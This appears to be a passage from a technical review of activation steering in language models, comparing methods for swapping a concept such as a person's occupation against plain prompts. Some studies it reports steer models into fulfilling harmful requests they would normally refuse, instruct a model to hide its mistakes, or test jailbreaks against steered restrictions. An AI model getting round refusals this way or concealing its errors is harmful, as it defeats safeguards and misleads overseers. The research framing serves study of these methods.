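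Karvonen and colleagues also devised a test that separates occupation from gender, using the same short biographies as the REMEDI job experiment. They train a classifier on male professors and female nurses only, so that it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then remove the 20 autoencoder features most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession vary independently. If the features contain gender and little else, the classifier should get better at recognising the profession. Another version uses attorneys and teachers. Matryoshka autoencoders again did best, while most other kinds got worse as they grew larger. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders split a concept into more pieces. The test concerns only a classifier, so it doesn't show what the language model would write about a female attorney.

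Improving an autoencoder in other respects may not improve isolation. *C²R* (2026) reduced two common flaws, in which a concept splits across several features or a more specific feature absorbs it, but its RAVEL score stayed about the same as the baseline's. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports that its design scored 0.65 on isolation, better than the alternatives.

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran the city tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The answer should change in half the tests and stay the same in the rest, so making no edit would again score about 50%. At its best layer in Llama, DAS scored 83% for continent, 70% for language and 64% for country. Autoencoder features scored 72%, 57% and 57%, worse than choosing individual numbers from the hidden state (80%, 64% and 59%). In Gemma, those two approaches were within a point of each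 other on continent and language, but the autoencoder was nine points behind on country. DAS did best on all three attributes in both models, but it had the most help, since it learned its directions from examples of the desired answers.

### Why one edit changes several attributes

An edit moves the hidden state along every direction that isn't perpendicular to the edit. If a "lawyer" vector of length 4 has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction for "man", adding the vector also moves the state 0.8 units in the "man" direction.

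Some of this overlap comes from the examples used to find the directions. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues on photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The two directions were nearly the same, so steering an image generator towards "necktie" also produced moustaches. The swap direction for Anna can pick up gender in the same way, unless gender and occupation vary independently in the examples.

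The balance needn't be perfect. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values of tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and deliberately correlated some of these properties. Linear probes identified the properties about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and less well beyond that.

In the same experiments, most autoencoder features were sensitive to only one property, but steering the top feature for a property often changed several others. Klerings and colleagues had the same problem with their nearly perpendicular directions for tense and aspect. Later layers combine information from the state, so perpendicular changes at one layer can affect the same output words.

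A much larger survey of side effects supports the same conclusion. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering towards one behaviour, such as conciseness, affected each of 67 behaviours in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant effect, typically 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

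One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric, which a symmetric similarity measure can't capture. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how a direction changes as it passes through the later layers, then applying a probe for the other behaviour. Without any steering, this method correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease 68–78% of the time. They steered whole texts, so their rates may not apply to an edit at one name, but the asymmetry is a good reason to test a swap from nurse to lawyer separately from the reverse.

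Side effects can also cancel out in an average, so the average change can be small even when most scores have changed. *SteeringSafety* (2025) classified 990 changes in untargeted scores, across three models and five steering methods, as harmful (515), beneficial (343) or zero (132).

### COAST: choosing the least disruptive edit

There are many ways to move a state a given distance towards "lawyer", and they disturb the rest of the state to different degrees. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage as the expected squared change along all the other concept directions. Nobody has a full list of those directions, so they estimate the damage from hidden states $x$ on ordinary text:

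$$\text{damage} = (h' - h)^\top\, \Sigma\, (h' - h) \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

The COAST method searches for the edited state $h'$ with the least damage among all states that have the same length as $h$ and a chosen cosine with the target direction. MidSteer also looks for the smallest sufficient change, but it weights changes in all directions equally, while COAST gives more weight to changes along directions where ordinary hidden states have large values.

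For example, suppose the state is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the target direction is (1, 0, 0) and the desired cosine is 0.6. Rotating the state straight towards the target gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which shrinks the second and third numbers by a fifth. Suppose also that a change to the second number does nine times as much damage as an equal change to either of the others. COAST would then produce about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56). This almost preserves the second number but shrinks the third more, and lowers the total damage from 0.52 to 0.43.

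Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights, steering them to comply with requests that they would normally refuse. They measured side effects on six benchmarks of general ability, each with 100 questions. At the same rate of steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with simple addition. Compared with the straight rotation, though, COAST made little difference:

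| Model | Steering success: rotation | Steering success: COAST | Accuracy: rotation | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

Most of the advantage over addition therefore seems to come from rotating the state without changing its length, and little from the weighting that distinguishes COAST. On Qwen, accuracy fell as damage rose on all six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But the researchers varied the damage by changing the steering strength, and almost any measure of edit size would rise with strength while accuracy fell.

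The weighting protects directions that have large values in ordinary text, so it would give little protection to a direction that matters only for Anna, such as one for her home town.

### Supervised transcoder replacement

Instead of adjusting the edit, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, change the part of the model that receives it. They replace one layer's MLP with a transcoder, a much wider network in which only a small share of the features are active at a time. The rest of the model stays fixed. They train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector, using three losses:

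- With steering on, the model should show the target behaviour.
- With steering on, its responses to a set of protected prompts should match the original model's.
- With steering off, all its responses should match the original model's.

They then freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector and fit an ordinary steering method to the new features. They hope training has separated the target behaviour from the protected one, so that the steering method doesn't need its own safeguard for the protected behaviour.

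In the experiment, the target was a preference for accepting correction, and the protected behaviour was refusing harmful requests. The table gives results for contrastive activation addition, with 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets that Yu and colleagues kept out of training. The target score is the average probability, in percent, of the answer that accepts correction.

| Model | Condition | Target score | Harmful requests fulfilled |
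|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | No steering | 77.1 | 11.4% |
| | Steering | 80.3 | 45.9% |
| | Steering with transcoder | 79.5 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 76.7 | 17.2% |
| | Steering | 83.2 | 25.8% |
| | Steering with transcoder | 82.2 | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | No steering | 73.2 | 10.9% |
| | Steering | 81.5 | 32.8% |
| | Steering with transcoder | 84.1 | 12.3% |

On the smallest model, ordinary steering raised the target score by only three points and quadrupled the rate of harmful answers. The transcoder removed most of that side effect and kept most of the gain. On the largest model, the transcoder raised the target score to 78.2 without any steering, so it accounted for nearly half of the 11-point gain.

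These reductions are much larger than COAST's improvement over rotation, but achieving them requires deciding in advance what to protect and collecting examples of it. Protecting Anna's birthplace and gender would require training prompts about both, and might not protect her age. Training also produces a slightly different model, which is less suitable for studying how the original represents occupations.

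### A test set for Anna

A test needs a story with more facts and more people in it than the original prompt, for example: "Maria is a nurse. Anna, who grew up in Porto, has worked with her on the ward for ten years. Tom is a porter there." After the swap at "Anna", the model completes further sentences:

| Group | Text to complete | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | "Anna's occupation is" | Lawyer |
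| Indirect questions | "At university, Anna studied" | Law |
| Attributes that should not move | "Anna grew up in" and "Anna left early because" | Porto, she |
| Other people | "Maria works as a" and "Tom works as a" | Nurse, porter |
| Ordinary text | An encyclopedia paragraph after the story | Predicted as well as before |

Indirect questions detect edits that have only made the word "lawyer" more likely. Researchers should list the acceptable consequences before they see the results, because otherwise they could easily excuse any change. They should also decide how to treat the hospital ward in the story. If the model continues the story with Anna as the hospital's lawyer, the continuation fits both the edit and the text, so it should count as a success.

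The question about Porto is fairly easy because the model can look up the answer in the story. A harder test is to swap the occupations of well-known people and ask where they were born, so that the model has to recall the answer from what it knows about the name.

The other people should appear both before and after Anna. An edit at Anna's name cannot alter the hidden states of earlier tokens, so those at Maria's name, which comes before it, stay the same. Attention can carry the change to the hidden states at Tom's name, which comes after it. The model's answer to a later question about Maria can still change, because the question also comes after the edit.

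When testing whether the edit changed the model's predictions on ordinary text, the test paragraph has to come after the edited name. Otherwise the edit cannot affect the paragraph and a perfect score is guaranteed, as it was for REMEDI on neighbouring subjects.

Recording probabilities is better than recording only the top answer, which is all that RAVEL scores. If the probability of "she" falls from 98% to 80%, the top answer stays the same, but about one continuation in five may no longer refer to Anna as "she". Running the same questions with the random vectors from the sweep shows how much of the change comes from the size of the edit alone.

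Each group needs its own score and many more examples than the table contains, with different names, towns and phrasings. With 100 independent questions in a group, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a second edit that scores 93% is not clearly better.

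## Comparing the edit with a written prompt

The obvious alternative to editing the model's hidden state for Anna is to write "Anna is a lawyer" in the prompt. That takes seconds, requires no concept directions or layer sweep, and works on models that people can use only through a website. An edit is worth the trouble only if it does something that a good prompt can't. REMEDI beat a prompt on GPT-J, but it was trained on 5,000 examples, while the prompt was one untuned sentence. In larger comparisons from 2025, prompts usually did better than edits. Since then, better-trained edits have matched prompts on several tasks.

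### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers usually choose an edit's layer and strength by trying dozens of settings, so they should also try several wordings of the prompt. They should choose both the settings and the wording using questions that are not in the final test. Wording probably matters for Anna, because "Anna is a lawyer" conflicts with the ward in her story. Changing the prompt to "Anna left nursing last year and now works as a lawyer" removes the conflict.

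The edit and the prompt should also be based on the same examples. If the edit is computed from 50 stories about lawyers, the prompt should include some of them, or the person writing it should at least read them first.

Finally, the same judge has to score the outputs of both methods for fluency and for how well they express the target concept. One way to account for both qualities is to adjust the edit until its text is as coherent as the prompted text, then compare how well each expresses the target. Another is to combine the scores so that a failure on either makes the total low.

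### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach. It tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The model had to answer an ordinary instruction and include the concept in its answer, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge while explaining some code. For each concept, the methods that learn from examples used 144 texts, half of which contained the concept. For the prompt baseline, another language model wrote a steering prompt to put before the instruction.

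A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with a zero anywhere scores 0, so an incoherent stream of legal words and a fluent answer that never mentions the law both score 0.

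They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept. The detection score below is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edits at several layers) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
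| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered the models best, and its lead grew with model size. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while difference of means stayed at 0.24. The linear probe detected concepts nearly as well as any other method but was almost useless for steering. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector to both detect and steer concepts. It came closest to prompting among the single-vector edits.

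The prompt did better than the edits, with less tuning. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths of each edit on five instructions per concept and tested the best strength on five other instructions, but they made no comparable search over prompts. However, the models they tested had been trained at length to follow written instructions, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think can make the prompt seem an unfair baseline. This complaint is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a direction captures a concept, but someone who only wants the right output has no reason to discount the prompt's advantage.

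The task in AxBench also differs from a concept swap, because it adds a concept to a whole answer without removing another concept or attaching the new one to a particular person.

### Better features and better training

The autoencoder features did badly in AxBench partly because their automatic descriptions were poor. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features by matching their activity to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On Gemma 2 9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompts also improved, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. They remained ahead overall, but most of the gap disappeared on the concept score alone.

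That result covers only the concepts for which a good feature was found. A practitioner who needs "lawyer" can't switch to another occupation just because its feature is cleaner. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to text that was plainly about the right topic, so small differences on AxBench may not mean much. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which is more useful in research than in a product.

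Other work improved the training. The trained vectors in AxBench learned only to make the example answers more likely. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use pairs of answers instead, one with the concept ($y_c$) and one without ($y$). Their method, RePS, trains the edit to increase

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log p(y_c) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y)$$

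where the probabilities come from the edited model and the vertical bars denote an answer's length. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1, and is larger if the unedited model finds the answer with the concept much less likely than the ordinary one. An earlier method penalised edits for moving far from the original model's behaviour. RePS drops this penalty, since an answer about code that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is something the original model would almost never write. Training also practises the reverse edit, which removes the vector's projection and should bring back the ordinary answer.

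On layer 20 of the 9B model, a single vector trained this way scored 0.892, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1 and 1.075 for the prompt.

### Traits, professions and public figures

An average over 500 concepts doesn't show which kinds of attribute suit an edit. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in five categories on Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour they built a difference-of-means vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. The written prompt was "You are", followed by a description of the persona and the question. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

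| Category | Edit | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In the fifth category, style and formatting, the edit handled double spacing well but often did worse than the prompt on capital letters.

The finding closest to Anna's case is for professions such as doctor, where the edit scored 40 to 60 points below the prompt. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge that an identity requires.

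Other experiments don't fit that explanation well. When Deng and colleagues swapped China for Nigeria, the model produced the right capital, currency and language. After a REMEDI edit, GPT-J invented an Italian career for Euler. Both edits changed what the model represented about something named in the text, and the rest of the network could then supply matching facts. Bas and Novak instead pushed the model's own voice towards "doctor" at one middle layer. The location of the edit may therefore matter as much as the kind of attribute, in which case an edit at Anna's name could do better than their figures suggest.

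The edit produced much lower-quality text than prompts did. Average coherence was 49.3 with the edit and about 88 with prompts, and average relevance to the question was 44.0 against roughly 80. These averages cover all trials, so if those include the strongest edits, which nearly destroyed coherence, the averages overstate the damage at a sensible strength. Trait scores might also have been higher for the edits with a sweep over layers, and for the prompts with a better template. The study is also inconsistent about which model it used for the prompt baseline, which is Llama 3.1 8B in the methods and Llama 2 70B in one caption.

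### Treating a prompt as an edit

A prompt also changes hidden states, because the tokens that follow it read from it through attention. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this change directly. They took an answer that a model had written under an instruction such as "always agree with the user", and ran the model over it twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without. At each token $i$ of the answer, the effect of the instruction is

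$$\Delta_i = h_i(\text{with instruction}) - h_i(\text{without instruction})$$

The length of $\Delta_i$ varied a great deal across tokens. The instruction had strong effects around sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery, and hardly any effect on many of the tokens in between. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it is either too strong at most tokens or too weak at those where the instruction had strong effects.

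They then trained simpler edits to reproduce these differences, and call the result prompt steering replacement (PSR). The edit still uses one direction $z$ per layer, but a small formula sets its strength from the current hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w^\top h + b)$$

Training finds $z$, $w$ and $b$. A token gets no edit when $w^\top h + b$ is −1, and its edit is twice as large when the value is 2 as when it is 1. In the version that worked best on personas and AxBench, training minimises the squared difference between the edited states and the prompted ones. When Heyman and Vandeputte generated training answers with the model itself, they kept mainly those in which the prompt had worked. Because the edit is trained mainly on the prompt's successes, it can end up more reliable than the prompt.

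They first compared the methods on three persona traits (evil, flattery and making things up). They adjusted each edit until the text it produced was as coherent as the prompted text, then scored the trait from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Copy of the prompt, one layer, fixed strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
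| Copy of the prompt, one layer, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Copy of the prompt, all layers, fixed strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Copy of the prompt, all layers, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

At equal coherence, the most common kind of steering vector scored less than half as high as the prompt. Varying the strength by token helped a lot when the edit acted at one layer. It made little difference when the edit acted at every layer, and a fixed strength was slightly better on the smallest model. This is probably because later layers can redistribute the effect of an edit applied equally to every token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the hidden states under the fixed edit came to resemble the prompted states in later layers.

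On AxBench, the all-layer copy also beat the prompt. These scores are for layer 20, where the concepts came from. HyperSteer (2025) trains a second network to turn a written instruction into an edit, much as REMEDI does with a description.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
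| Copy of the prompt, all layers, varying strength | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The copy scored higher than the prompted model because it put more of the concept into its answers, though they were somewhat less relevant. On the 2B model, the concept score rose from 0.72 to 1.06, while the score for following the instruction fell from 1.76 to 1.43. Both changes were smaller on the 9B model. The edit also had the advantage of learning each concept from 72 answers by a stronger model, none of which were in the prompt. A prompt that included a few of those answers would have been a stronger baseline.

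### Where prompts still win

The prompt outperformed the edit most clearly on formatting instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte tested 12 types of instruction, such as writing without commas or answering in a fixed number of sections, and used a script to check whether each answer complied. The table gives the percentage that did. The second column is for the all-layer copy, trained here to make good answers likely instead of matching the prompted states. The third column is for the prompt combined with a single-layer edit.

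| Model | Prompt | Edit | Prompt and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

The edit did about as well as the prompt or slightly worse on three models, and much worse on Gemma 2 9B. One cause is that five of the 12 instruction types include a detail that varies between requests. For example, a vector for "several sections" can't specify that a user wants three. Without those five types, the edit beat the prompt by 5 to 11 points on three models but still did worse on Gemma 2 9B. For some instructions, training barely brought the edited states closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that a single direction per layer is too simple to reproduce them.

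A prompt can also easily describe an occupation in detail, such as "a lawyer in Lisbon who handles shipping insurance". One vector may be enough for "lawyer", but the longer description would need either a new vector or a combination of several that nobody has tested together.

There may be no need to choose between the edit and the prompt. In the last column, adding the edit to the prompt raised compliance by 7 to 24 points and lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. For Anna, this would mean writing in the prompt that she is a lawyer and also editing the hidden state at her name.

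### What short edits show about prompts

The prompt comes at the start of the text and affects the answer only through attention or through the words the model has already written. Zhu and Zhu asked whether an edit to an existing token could have the same effect as an extra token in the prompt.

Within one attention head, a token reads a weighted average of the values $v_j$ that earlier tokens offer, with weights $a_j$:

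$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

A new prompt token adds $a_p v_p$ to the numerator and $a_p$ to the denominator. Editing an existing token $n$ gives exactly the same output if the edit changes its weight to $a_n + a_p$ and its value to the weighted average of $v_n$ and $v_p$. For example, suppose the existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and the prompt token would have weight 3 and value 6. The edited token then needs weight 4 and value 5, since $4 \times 5 = 1 \times 2 + 3 \times 6$. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition, some change to the hidden state makes both changes.

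The proof covers one head at one layer, with the other hidden states held fixed. Each later token also has its own attention weights, so an edit that matches the prompt's effect on one token may not match it on another. In OLMo 3 7B, the measured mismatch tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens the edit replaced. One vector is therefore a more plausible substitute for a short instruction than for a page of background about Anna.

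The short edits described earlier suggest that a prompt may get much of its effect by setting how the answer starts. In one example, after an edit at the prompt's last token, the model began its reply to a request for drug synthesis steps with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without any further edit. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt also continues to influence the model at later turning points, which a short edit can't do directly. It isn't clear how much that later influence matters once the answer is under way.

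### When an edit can succeed where a prompt fails

A prompt may fail because the model gives part of its context too little weight. GPT-J had this problem in the REMEDI job experiment, but it was nearly absent in Llama-2-13B. The newer comparisons don't test for it, because their prompts are short and place the instruction close to the question. A suitable test would state Anna's new job once, early in a very long story, and compare that prompt with an edit at her name near the end.

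A strong habit or stored association can also override the prompt. Zhu and Zhu ran a small test of this on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, asking for the final answer to a mathematics problem either in a box, which models seem to use by default, or in plain text. Prompting worked well for the box, but steering gave stronger control for plain text. They suggest that the plain-text instruction had to overcome the habit of boxing answers. This test concerned formatting, though, and a stored fact about a person may behave differently. A better test would use the facts in CounterFact to compare a tuned prompt with an edit on the same recent model. Well-chosen examples raised the success rate of prompts to 92% in experiments by Wang and colleagues, so the edit would have to be very good to do better.

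Other text in the prompt may contradict the instruction, as the ward does in Anna's story. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told it to hide its mistakes. Honesty edits raised its score to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence of 87 to 89. In a social deduction game where impostors win by lying, editing only the impostors along the same direction raised the honest side's win rate from 49% to 80% or 95%, depending on the method. So an edit can override written instructions in a large model. The study compared the edits with replacing the bad system prompt with a good one. It didn't test adding a correction after the bad prompt, so a second instruction might also have worked.

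RePS provides more direct evidence. Wu, Yu and colleagues used either a written instruction or an edit to make models avoid a concept, then tried to get round the restriction with prompts called jailbreaks. The jailbreaks defeated the written instruction but not the edit, which puts no sentence in the context for an attacker to argue with or cancel.

The remaining case is an attribute that people can recognise but can't easily describe, such as a particular writer's style. An edit seems well suited to this, because a vector can be computed from examples alone. AxBench can't test it, since every concept there starts as a written description, and PSR needs a working prompt to copy. A fair test would compare the edit with a prompt containing the same examples, which none of these studies did. The comparison would matter little for Anna, because "lawyer" is easy to write in a prompt.

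### Practical costs

An edit requires access to the model's hidden states, which rules out models available only as an online service. It also requires examples, which someone has to write or pay for another model to generate. The honesty edits used 50 scenarios, AxBench used 144 texts per concept, and the persona experiments used 1,000 answers with each trait and 1,000 without it, before filtering.

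Searching for a strength adds to the work. AxBench generated 140 answers per concept to cover 14 strengths, and Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 for each feature. Testing several layers multiplies these numbers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* attributes much of the poor record of earlier edits to unsuitable training data and badly chosen layers, so skipping this work is risky. All of it has to be repeated for each new model, because one model's directions have no meaning in another model's hidden states.

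A prompt may need rewording for a new model, but anyone can read it and understand the instruction. It takes slightly more computation than the edit, because the model has to process the extra words each time, while adding a vector takes almost none. The difference is negligible for a four-word sentence about Anna, but it could matter for a service that puts several pages of instructions before each of millions of requests, if an edit could replace those instructions.
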